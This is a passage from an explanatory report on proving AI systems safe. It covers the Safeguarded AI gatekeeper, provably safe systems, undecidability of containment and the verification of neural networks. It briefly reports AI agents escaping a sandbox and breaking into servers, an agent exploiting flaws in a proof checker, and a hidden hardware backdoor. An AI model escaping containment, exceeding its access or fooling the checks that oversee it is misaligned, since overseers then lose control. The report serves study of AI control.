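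The word "harm" needs a point of comparison. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) gives a sample specification that requires a probability below one in 10,000 that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. That could suit a system that fine-tunes a power grid, but for the insulin pump it would allow almost any overdose, because a patient whose pump did nothing would soon be gravely ill anyway. A better comparison is the treatment the patient would otherwise receive. The joint paper suggests a more flexible definition, in which an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different event would have led to a better outcome. Doctors and patients would still have to choose the default.

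Engineers can reduce these risks by comparing the world model's predictions with what happens and switching to a simpler backup system when the two diverge. Stopping all insulin would be dangerous, so the pump's backup might be a fixed background dose set by a doctor. Engineers can also let a guarantee expire after, say, a month and require a new one. Both precautions help with a patient who slowly becomes more sensitive to insulin, but neither protects much against a single sensor error that causes an overdose within hours.

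Critics doubt that the approach can work outside such narrow settings. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that it goes far beyond the calculations structural engineers make for bridges, because it promises formal guarantees about the real world. Proponents reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Making the assumptions explicit is useful, but they could still be false.

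They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This argument is weaker because the accurate model might exist only in the AI's weights, where no expert can audit it. A guarantee also has to cover every possible course of events, not just the one in which a plan succeeds.

### Persuading a regulator

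Medical regulators approve devices without a mathematical proof of safety. In 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first insulin pump that adjusts its own background doses. In the main trial, just over 120 people used it for about three months without a severe episode of low glucose. That is roughly 30 patient-years, far too few to establish a rate of one in a million.

The decision was still reasonable, because a regulator can consider things that a proof leaves out. It can compare a pump with the injections patients already use, which also cause overdoses. It can ask about infections, confusing screens and painkillers without defining any of them mathematically, and it can order a recall if accidents occur. Manufacturers in several industries organise such evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

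However, legal proof depends on the regulator's judgement and independence. Boeing persuaded the Federal Aviation Administration that the 737 MAX was safe. Mathematical proof is less vulnerable to a persuasive company, because a checking program will reject a false step no matter who wrote it, but the company could still persuade people to accept a convenient world model.

### Agreement among experts

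The Statement on Superintelligence, a letter organised by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, appeared on 22 October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that "it will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it, according to the institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates. Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) covers the bans that legislators in Britain and the United States had proposed by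 September 2026.

For the insulin system, this standard would require most diabetes specialists to agree that such pumps are safe, and patients to accept them. The specialists could base their view on a proof, on trials or on years of experience. They might reject a valid proof because they knew about paracetamol. Expert agreement can therefore take account of weaknesses in the other kinds of evidence, but its reliability depends on what the experts know, which may be very little for a new kind of system.

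The Statement leaves a government much to decide. It does not specify who counts as a scientist, or how many of them may disagree before a consensus is no longer broad. "Will be done safely" is a forecast about a technology that does not exist, so the experts would have to judge a method of building it before they could examine the result. Public support is a separate requirement, since people might reject a safe system or welcome a dangerous one.

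The public may not distinguish between these standards. In a poll quoted in the comments on a forum post by plex, *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), 64% of respondents felt that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, though probably few of them meant a mathematical proof.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The most ambitious public attempt to build guaranteed safe AI is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government set up to fund high-risk research. David Dalrymple, the joint paper's first author, designed the programme and published its plan in early 2024.

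The plan centred on a "gatekeeper", an AI that would let another AI act only within agreed safety limits. Frontier models would help human experts write the world model and the specification. AI would also search for a proof, and training would adjust the system being checked to make it easier to verify. A small, formally verified program would make the final check. The system could go into use only if the probability of an unsafe course of events was below the limit for every starting condition in a defined set. Dalrymple hoped to demonstrate this in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials.

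The demonstration also had a political purpose. If AI behind gatekeepers could deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI, and make the world safe enough for superhuman agents within 15 years, Dalrymple thought that rival companies and countries might agree to use only that kind in the meantime.

Work began in mid-2024, with teams developing mathematical languages for world models, specifications and proofs. By April 2025 ARIA had also chosen nine teams to work on guarantees for practical applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme, for which it had set aside £18 million. In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the past year had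 been more capable than expected. A dedicated team now seemed much less valuable to him, because ordinary models would probably soon have many of the abilities it was supposed to develop.

ARIA later dropped the next round of projects on physical systems such as power grids, though it let existing ones finish. It explains on its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, that the original plan relied on the possibility that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available", which events had disproved. A gatekeeper protects people only from the systems behind it, so it loses much of its value once anyone can use an equally capable model without one.

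Nora Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, published a new plan in May 2026. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, and the £18 million goes towards open-source tools that help large numbers of AI agents write proofs. Cybersecurity comes first, and medical-device controllers, which would include the insulin pump, are on a long list of possible later uses.

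By early December 2026 ARIA was backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android phones. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, ARIA's case for this work, describes eight-week sprints meant to let teams keep aiming higher as AI improves. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA changed course before anyone had tried the full gatekeeper, so its experience is not evidence that the idea is impossible. But a government that demanded such a guarantee for a frontier model today would have no working example. The new projects mostly seek proofs about software and hardware, whose specifications are far more exact than "do no harm".

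The new plan also leaves open how much of the work people can hand to AI. A proof checker will catch a false proof from an unreliable model, but it cannot detect that a specification the model helped write is missing something important. One of the unsettled questions Ammann lists is whether frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030".

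## The argument that only proof is enough

ARIA's new plan uses proof to make particular pieces of software safer. Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro claim much more for it in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), a paper with the subtitle "The Only Path to Controllable AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI far more capable than people, or a person using one, will find and exploit any weakness in a system.
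2. Only mathematical proof and the laws of physics bind every adversary, however capable.
3. People can state the requirements that matter precisely enough to prove that a system meets them.
4. AI can find the proofs, and simple programs that people understand can check them.
5. Provably safe systems are therefore the only route to AGI that people can control.

Training a model to behave well does not meet this standard, because other people can undo the training. Early in 2023 Meta gave academic researchers access to a language model, and somebody leaked the weights within a week. Tests do not meet it either, since they can reveal problems but cannot show that there are none.

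### The design

The basic component is proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it obeys a stated rule. George Necula developed the idea in the 1990s. Suppose a computer gives each program 1,000 memory slots, numbered 0 to 999, and forbids it to read any others. Before reading slot *i*, the program tests whether *i* is between 0 and 999. The attached proof lists every read with the test that guards it, and the computer checks this list before running the program.

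Finding a proof for a long program can be very hard, but a checker only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier ones. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for a system called Metamath that takes about 300 lines of Python and can handle proofs from any part of mainstream mathematics.

Provably compliant hardware is hardware with a proof that it meets its specification, such as a chip that runs only proof-carrying code. A provable contract is a rule that secure hardware enforces by checking a proof before it allows an action. For example, a machine that makes DNA would not start until its chip had checked a proof that the order was permissible. A meta-contract sets the rules for changing other contracts, perhaps by a vote.

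These parts are meant to back one another up. In one of the paper's scenarios, terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. The design software, the chips it runs on, the DNA machine and the drones would each require a proof, so the terrorists would have to get past all four. Chips could also be designed to need a steady supply of digital tokens that soon expire. Whoever issued the tokens could then stop the supply and shut down every AI system that depended on it.

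Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of the powerful systems people eventually deploy would not be neural networks, because the inside of a language model looks too messy to verify. They would use neural networks to discover knowledge and methods, then have AI rewrite these as ordinary code with proofs.

### Whether an adversary will find every flaw

Tegmark and Omohundro use Gödel's completeness theorem to argue that a system without a proof of safety must have a flaw. Under this theorem, anything true in every situation that a set of axioms allows can be proved from those axioms. A computer has only finitely many possible states. They conclude that if no proof of its safety exists, some sequence of events must lead to a violation, and a powerful enough AI may well find it.

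If a computer is safe and has a complete mathematical description, then a proof of its safety exists in principle. One could list every state the machine can reach, and if none were harmful, the list would be a proof. But a machine with just 300 bits of memory has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, about 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A safe machine might therefore have a proof that nobody can find or even write down, so failing to find one does not show that the machine is dangerous.

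In *Provably Safe AI* (2023), a review of the paper, Peter McCluskey writes that the argument seems reasonable only if people ask for exactly the safety properties they need and can search for proofs with unlimited computing power. If they ask for more than they need, a harmless system may fail to get a proof.

Adversaries cannot search 10⁹⁰ states either, but their job is easier than the testers'. Kang and Kim (2026) explain in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* that one working attack proves a system unsafe, while passing tests proves it safe only if the tests are known to cover every case. OpenAI had tested the sandbox that its agents escaped from in July. The premise is therefore too strong as a certainty, but it is sensible for designers to assume that attackers will try things the testers did not.

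### What proof and physics leave open

In a comment on McCluskey's review, Omohundro called mathematical proof and the laws of physics the "only two absolute guarantees". But a proof guarantees its conclusion only if its assumptions hold, and some of the assumptions in this design are unproven. Provable contracts would rely on digital signatures, for example to tell a real token from a forged one. The usual security proofs for signatures assume that some mathematical problem, such as factoring very large numbers, is too hard for the attacker to solve. Nobody has proved that it is, so a sufficiently capable AI might forge a signature without violating any theorem.

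The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), objects that a proof based on current physics may become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Omohundro answers, in the comments on Andrew Dickson's essay about formal verification, that known physics already describes everything in ordinary human experience, and that any gaps concern things like black holes and the early universe.

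That mostly deals with Goertzel's worry, but engineers can't design a lock or a laboratory directly from the fundamental laws. Another commenter said that someone who knew only quantum field theory, and had never seen water freeze, would have no idea how it freezes under pressure. Engineers use approximate models that rest partly on experiments, so their proofs hold for the approximation.

Dickson's 2024 essay shows how much such a proof can omit. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to guarantee that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs. The guarantee did not cover failures caused by a defective transistor, and it did not ensure a successful landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about 20% of the risk to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of it.

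Dickson also asks how anyone would know that a physical machine matches the one described in the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro mention an attack that adds a hidden capacitor, a part that stores electric charge, to a chip. A rarely used instruction charges the capacitor a little at a time until it opens a back door. A proof about the chip's logic would still be valid, because the logic does not include the capacitor. Tegmark and Omohundro list detecting such tampering and ensuring that sensors are reliable as unsolved problems. Dickson concludes that any guarantee about a physical machine would need continuous, intensive inspection, which would give outsiders access to sensitive equipment.

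Kang and Kim point out that even if the model and the specification are right, a proof can mislead in two other ways. The checker may have a bug and accept an invalid proof, or the axioms may contradict each other, in which case anything could be proved from them. Contradictory axioms are unlikely, since mathematicians have studied the common systems for a century.

Tegmark and Omohundro also expect AI to manipulate, bribe and blackmail people, which is one reason they don't want a few individuals to hold the keys to dangerous equipment. But people still have to write the contracts and vote on changes to them. If an AI persuaded voters to loosen a rule, every chip would correctly enforce the looser rule.

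### The specification problem

The requirement that legislators care about most, that AI must not harm people, is among the hardest to write as mathematics. McCluskey suggests a more modest requirement, that an AI must refuse to help terrorists spread harmful viruses. A commenter replied that nobody knows how to define "virus", "terrorist" or "help" in terms of a program's inputs and outputs.

The same commenter explained that even "dog" is too difficult to specify. The best available function for telling whether a picture shows a dog is a trained neural network, and using it as the specification would mean trusting one network to check another.

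For the DNA machine, the hard part is defining and predicting harm to a human body. Dickson argues that predicting precisely what a new virus would do requires simulating it in a complete human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of living matter covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also require data on the body's starting state. When scientists at Google mapped one-millionth of a human brain, the data took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain would take about a million times as much. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing tool, says the proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

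A reader of Dickson's essay objected that the real proposals are narrower, such as a machine that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. The objection is only partly fair, because Tegmark and Omohundro do imagine design software that makes something only if it is "provably safe for humans". But the narrower version is much more practical. Engineers could specify that the machine must never make a strand containing any sequence on a given list, and checking that would not require simulating a body. The rule would not stop someone from making a new virus that isn't on the list, or from making short, permitted fragments and joining them together later.

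Tegmark and Omohundro reply that proof can be very useful before anyone has defined "don't harm humans". They would begin with requirements that are easy to state, such as keeping anyone without valid credentials out of a computer. In the discussion of McCluskey's review, Omohundro adds that a program must not expose private information or access memory outside its bounds. For biological laboratories, Omohundro would start by turning existing safety rules into a form that a machine can check. Omohundro believes such coarse rules are enough to prevent the worst outcomes.

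That belief is doubtful for harm that one system does to another. A commenter on Dickson's essay gives the example of a program that sends ordinary requests to a database server on the internet and happens to trigger an unknown flaw. Proving that a program will never do this would require a description of every system it might contact, including the undiscovered flaws. Forbidding programs to contact other systems would solve the problem but make most programs useless.

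The paper's design avoids this by protecting the target. If the server has a proof that no request can get past its access rules, it doesn't matter what the other program sends. Such proofs on Hugging Face's servers might have stopped the agents there in July, if they covered the flaws the agents used. But every important server would need them, including old ones that weren't built to be verified. Omohundro concedes that the years spent replacing such systems could involve "great hardship and loss of life".

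### Finding the proofs

The premise about AI's mathematical ability has held up best. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro cited a system that had proved 82.6% of a collection of Metamath theorems. Kang and Kim recount that in October 2026 OpenAI published more than 700 manuscripts of AI-generated mathematical proofs, many with versions that a computer can check. AI has also become better at writing code together with a proof that the code is correct. In a November 2025 talk, Tegmark reported success rates of 82% in the programming language Dafny and 27% in Lean.

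AI can also help find weaknesses in the checkers. Kang and Kim describe flaws that AI found during 2026 in the core of Lean, the part that decides whether a proof is valid. An OpenAI agent turned one of these flaws into two ways of proving a false statement. Lean's developers fixed them, and running a second, independent checker would reduce the danger. But a checker short enough to read is not necessarily correct.

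Turning a neural network into code that people can verify is a bigger obstacle. In a 2023 talk, Tegmark described a small network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracted the network's method as Python code, and the researchers then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly. Tegmark called this a toy example. Addition has an exact definition, but nobody has a comparable definition of good medical advice.

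Tegmark and Omohundro argue that converting what a network has learned into ordinary code need not reduce performance, because networks are better at learning but code can be just as efficient at carrying out what they have learned. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best, and expects that people will still use networks for some tasks and have to deal with the risks. Tegmark and Omohundro also admit that an AI might need to be at least as capable as AGI to turn everything it knows into code. In that case, the proofs would be available only after somebody had built the kind of AI they were supposed to make safe.

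McCluskey also points out that training a network requires running it before anyone has proved anything about it, but the design's chips run only code that comes with a proof. One solution would be to prove that nothing can leave the training computer except through the process that turns the network into verified code. But developers could not then experiment with a network to learn why its proof had failed. McCluskey thinks the paper plays down how much harder this would make development.

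### The argument that nobody can prove AI safe

Other researchers have used mathematics to argue almost the opposite, that nobody can establish the safety of a sufficiently capable AI. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) starts from the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every program and every input.

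Suppose somebody had a perfect harm checker, which could read any program and always say correctly whether it would harm people. Alfonseca and colleagues show how to turn it into something that Turing proved impossible:

1. Take any program *T* and any input *I*.
2. Write a new program that runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then, if *T* stops, does something harmful.
3. Ask the checker about the new program. It does harm exactly when *T* stops, so the checker's answer also reveals whether *T* stops.

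One can also see directly why no checker can be perfect. A program could run the checker on its own code, then do harm if the verdict is "safe" and do nothing if the verdict is "harmful", so either verdict would be wrong.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends Turing's result to many other properties of what a program computes, meaning which output it gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) relies on the theorem for part of its argument.

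*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) found that Rice's theorem does not in general settle whether one can decide if a machine is intelligent, moral or contained. Kang and Kim note, for instance, that escaping from a sandbox is something a program does while it runs, not a property of the function it computes. But the argument with *T* still rules out a perfect harm checker, because it doesn't use Rice's theorem. It needs only a definite harmful action and the freedom to run some other program first.

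#### Particular programs and arbitrary ones

Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that no algorithm can contain it. In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) answer that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers want to know about particular ones. Similarly, Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

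A proof about a particular program can cover infinitely many runs. To construct one, engineers look for a property that is true at the start, remains true after every step and rules out the harm, as in the proof about the traffic lights.

Alfonseca and colleagues knew that engineers verify restricted kinds of program, but thought such restrictions would make a machine useless against problems like epidemics and poverty. CSER replies that useful problems aren't arbitrary, so engineers could build a very capable AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose building AI from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned with human values, and requiring it to always stop after a finite time. A system that always stops could still do harm in a millisecond, and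 somebody would still have to specify what "aligned" means. But limiting how engineers build a system in these ways avoids the need to judge every possible program.

CSER's answer fits today's agents less well, because they constantly write and run new programs. In practice, controlling them depends on whether a gatekeeper can read each program and decide if it may run. Alfonseca and colleagues count a machine as containable only if the control prevents every harmful action and allows every harmless one. The task becomes possible if the gatekeeper may also reject harmless programs, because it could then reject everything or, more usefully, every program that comes without a valid proof.

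*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) shows that someone watching a program can confirm that it has broken a rule, but a gatekeeper that must back its approvals with checkable evidence cannot approve every safe program without also approving some unsafe ones. For example, a program could search the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and do harm only if it finds one. This program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have neither proved nor disproved.

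A time limit makes the question answerable, because the gatekeeper can run the program in isolation for the whole permitted time. No faster check is always right. Pérez-Acle tested eight gatekeepers on programs written to defeat them, and only the one that used the full time was correct. Random programs were much easier to judge. Of 2.2 million, 1.6% were unsafe, and watching for 128 steps caught every violation. The difficulty therefore comes mainly from programs designed to fool the gatekeeper, which are the ones Tegmark and Omohundro worry about.

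Their design blocks these programs. A program that waits for the gatekeeper's approval and then does harm will never have a valid proof of safety, so it never runs. The drawback is that the gatekeeper also rejects some safe programs. The Linux operating system already takes this approach with a type of add-on called eBPF, which it runs only if a verifier can establish that it is safe.

Crude rules can reject many safe programs. In Pérez-Acle's experiments with tiny abstract machines, the simplest rule accepted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. More elaborate proofs would allow more of the safe machines to be accepted. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, shows that any fixed, reliable verifier has a level of complexity beyond which it cannot certify compliant systems. Hasan sees this as a reason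 to prefer proof-carrying approaches, in which whoever submits a program must also find the proof. Even then, a fixed checker will never accept some safe programs.

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) shows that if an AI system is accurate, and people trust it to be accurate, then it cannot match human reasoning at recognising which programs do harm. One example is a program that does harm only if the system calls it safe. An accurate system can never call it safe, so the program never does harm. People who trust the system can work out that the program is safe, but the system cannot say so without making the answer wrong. This does not undermine Tegmark and Omohundro's design, because its checker only has to verify proofs, not reason as well as a person.

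### Which conclusions survive

The undecidability results rule out a universal inspector that gives the right verdict on every program. They leave open whether people can prove a particular AI system safe, and whether a gatekeeper can let through enough useful programs to be worth having. Alfonseca and colleagues titled their paper "Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained", which claims more than the paper supports, since they allow that approximate methods might make the error rate arbitrarily small, though never zero.

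Tegmark and Omohundro have a good case for proof where people can define the rule exactly and the attacker can act only through channels that the model includes. Rules about server access, memory use and forbidden DNA sequences come close to meeting these conditions. A valid proof covers attacks that no tester has thought of, and it is equally valid if an untrustworthy AI wrote it.

The paper's claim that proof is the *only* route to controllable AI depends on what "controllable" means. If it means a guarantee against every adversary, other methods fail, but so does the proposed design, because it relies on unproved assumptions about signatures, sensors and factories. If it means a low enough risk, people would have to compare proof with alternatives such as monitoring, or not building the most dangerous systems at all. The paper rejects these alternatives because they don't offer certainty,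 so it doesn't make that comparison.

The design would also have to cover nearly every powerful computer. A commenter on Dickson's essay pointed out that a hostile AGI could build its own infrastructure somewhere hidden, such as underground. Omohundro agreed that the problem was "potentially huge" and said that the final design would require all AI systems to operate under a single proven infrastructure. McCluskey estimated a roughly 50% chance that the strategy would significantly reduce the risk if the world coordinated to require it, but found it hard to see how that coordination would happen.

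## How far neural networks can be formally verified

Tegmark and Omohundro want to replace most neural networks with ordinary code because they consider the inside of a language model too messy to verify. Other researchers have spent years trying to verify the networks themselves. A network's owner has every weight and can describe the system exactly, which helps. But verification is difficult because a network can behave in an enormous number of different ways, a problem that begins to appear with only two inputs.

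### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a network has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, which can each be anything from 0 to 1. It has two hidden units and adds up their outputs:

- *h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)
- *h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)
- *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

Each unit is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces a negative total with zero. A unit is "on" when its total is positive and "off" otherwise. The task is to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5.

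The quickest method is to compute the range of each unit separately. The total *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so *h*₁ lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of *x*₁ − *x*₂ and *h*₂, so *y* is at most 2. These interval bounds are correct but too loose to prove or disprove that *y* ≤ 1.5. Since *h*₁ can reach 1 only if *x*₂ is 1, and *h*₂ can reach 1 only if *x*₂ is 0, they can't both reach 1 at once. The method doesn't account for this because it ignores that both units receive the same *x*₂.

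One can avoid this by taking the on and off cases of each unit in turn, because within each case the network is a simple linear formula:

| *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *y* | Largest possible *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | 0 |
| on | off | *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1 | 1 |
| off | on | *x*₁ − *x*₂ | 1 |
| on | on | 2*x*₁ − 1 | 1 |

So *y* never exceeds 1, which is more than enough.

Two units gave four cases, and each further unit that could be either on or off can double the number. With *n* such units, there can be up to 2ⁿ cases, so 300 units can give about 10⁹⁰. Some combinations can be skipped because they never occur. For example, a unit that is on only when *x*₁ is above 0.8 is never on at the same time as one that is on only when *x*₁ is below 0.2. But finding these combinations is part of the verification work.

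The number of cases also depends on which inputs the proof has to cover. Suppose *x*₁ lies between 0.9 and 1, and *x*₂ between 0.6 and 0.7. Then both units are always on, only one case remains, and interval bounds alone show that *y* is at most 1.1. Proving something about the inputs close to a given one is therefore much easier than proving it about all possible inputs, and a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify.

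### How verification programs avoid most of the cases

Linear relaxation replaces each undecided unit with straight lines that enclose it. When a total *z* lies between −1 and 1, max(0, *z*) is at most (*z* + 1)/2. Therefore *h*₁ ≤ (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 and *h*₂ ≤ (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2. Adding these bounds cancels *x*₂ and gives *y* ≤ *x*₁ + 0.5, which is at most 1.5. This proves the property without splitting into cases, because the linear bounds include *x*₂ as a variable and the intervals did not.

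Relaxation alone could not prove that *y* ≤ 1.2, although this is also true. If a bound is too loose, a branch-and-bound program splits one unit into its on and off cases and computes a new bound for each. Here it might start with *h*₁. If *h*₁ is off, *y* equals *h*₂, which is at most 1. If *h*₁ is on, the relaxed bound is still 1.5, so the program splits *h*₂ as well and finds that *y* is at most 1 either way. The program has then checked three cases instead of all four combinations of on and off. In a network with hundreds of units, a good bound at an early split can make millions of later cases unnecessary.

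Constraint solving looks for a violation instead. The program takes the network's equations, adds the requirement that *y* is greater than 1.5, and searches for an input that satisfies them all. Any such input is a counterexample. If the program establishes that none exists, it has proved the property.

### The aircraft networks of 2017

Until 2017, specialised tools could verify networks with only 10 to 20 hidden units. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified networks with 300 hidden units, which engineers had developed for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system receives the position, direction and speed of another aircraft and gives one of five pieces of advice: no conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

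An early version of the system looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which was a lot for certified aircraft computers. Engineers trained 45 small neural networks to replace the table, together taking up less than three megabytes. The networks produce advice for every point between the table's fixed entries. Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but it could still produce dangerous advice at points between those they had tried.

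Reluplex, written by Katz and colleagues, is a constraint solver that extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear equations and inequalities. During its search, it lets a unit's output differ temporarily from max(0, *z*), then repairs the mismatch. It splits a unit into cases only after five repairs. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about a tenth of the units was enough to settle the rest.

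The researchers proved that 42 of the networks never report "no conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. They proved another property, about distant and much slower aircraft, for 41 networks in about 110 hours of computing, but ran out of time on four. A related property was false for 35 networks, which tended to repeat their previous advice even when the other aircraft was far away. The researchers concluded that this behavior was acceptable, so the problem was the choice of property rather than the networks' safety.

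Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, even for simple properties. Many scheduling and packing problems are NP-complete too. Nobody knows a method that is always fast for any NP-complete problem, and finding one would give a fast method for all of them.

The network with two inputs shows why verification belongs to this family. If its inputs are always 0 or 1, *h*₁ is 1 exactly when both inputs are 1, and *h*₂ is 1 exactly when *x*₁ is 1 and *x*₂ is 0. ReLUs can therefore act as logic gates, and someone could build a network whose output reaches 1 only if the inputs solve a given logic puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every network could also solve every such puzzle quickly. However, NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and the networks people want to verify may be easier.

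### What the best tools could do in 2026

Since 2020, researchers have compared their verification tools in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest one, in which thirteen tools took part. The main part had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property to check and a time limit.

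The winner, α,β-CROWN, comes from a team led by the University of Illinois. It settled 3,164 of the problems, or 94%, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. It combines linear relaxation with branch-and-bound and runs on graphics processors, which can bound many cases at once. It settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, many in about two seconds each, within a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

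The tool's results on seven of the 24 sets of problems show how uneven the progress is:

| Networks | Number of weights | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Power-grid planning | 4,000 to 680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Photo recognition, 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photo recognition, chosen to be hard | not stated | 27 | 11 | 22 |
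| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGGNet16, photo recognition | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The overall figure of 94% makes verification look easier than it is. Researchers propose problems that tools have some chance of solving in the time allowed, and the participants vote on which sets count towards the main score. For most of the image networks, the property to be proved is local robustness, which means that changing each pixel of a particular photo by up to a small amount will not change the label the network gives it, so a proof for one photo of a dog does not cover another photo of the same dog.

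α,β-CROWN can settle every problem about VGGNet16, which has 138 million weights, but it leaves 77 of 200 problems undecided for two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 weights each. This is partly because some of the VGGNet16 problems allow changes to only one pixel, so most of the network's units stay on or stay off whatever the change. The transformer problems allow changes to every pixel, and transformers contain operations that are harder to approximate with straight lines than a ReLU is.

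Researchers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks that sort small photos into ten categories. One network labels 83.5% of test photos correctly, and α,β-CROWN can prove that the label is correct and stable for 66.0% when each colour value may change by up to 2 of its 255 steps. A network of the same design trained to withstand changes of 8 steps labels 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%.

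Some proofs cover everything a network might encounter. One set of problems asks whether small controllers, with a few thousand weights at most, keep a machine within its safety limits from every state in a defined range. Three tools settled all 12 problems. α,β-CROWN settled all 80 problems in another set, about keeping a quadrotor drone stable. But the drone in those problems is a neural network trained to imitate a drone's motion, so the proofs apply to a real drone only as far as the imitation is accurate.

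Four tools solved all 100 of the competition's networks built from logic puzzles with up to 100 yes-or-no variables, although NP-completeness might have been expected to make these networks hard to verify. Harder puzzles certainly exist.

### Whether to believe the verifier

Verification tools are large programs and can have bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, on a set of problems designed to hide violations from the usual search methods. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 of the vision-transformer problems, far more than the winner. However, the people who proposed that set had removed most of the false properties, so a wrong answer of "proved" would probably have gone unnoticed. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other problems, which is a reason to be cautious about its perfect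 score.

Rounding is a subtler problem, because most tools treat a network's arithmetic as exact, while computers round numbers. An input very close to the limit can therefore violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. Katz and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that they could not fully guarantee their results because they used rounded arithmetic themselves. In 2026 the competition's organisers still described their rules on borderline counterexamples as a compromise.

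Tegmark and Omohundro's design relies on proofs that a short, simple program can check. The competition doesn't yet require such proofs, which its organisers describe as a longer-term goal. For now, people trust a tool's verdict largely because the tool has done well in tests, even though verification is supposed to improve on testing.

AI is making verification tools much easier to build. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems without a wrong answer. Two people at Stony Brook University built it in two months by having Anthropic's Claude write the code.

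### A guarantee based on sampling

The methods so far all examine the inside of a network. Randomized smoothing only requires running the network, so it can be used on networks of any size. To label a photo, a program makes many copies (say, 1,000), adds random noise to the pixels of each, runs the network on them all, and returns the most common label.

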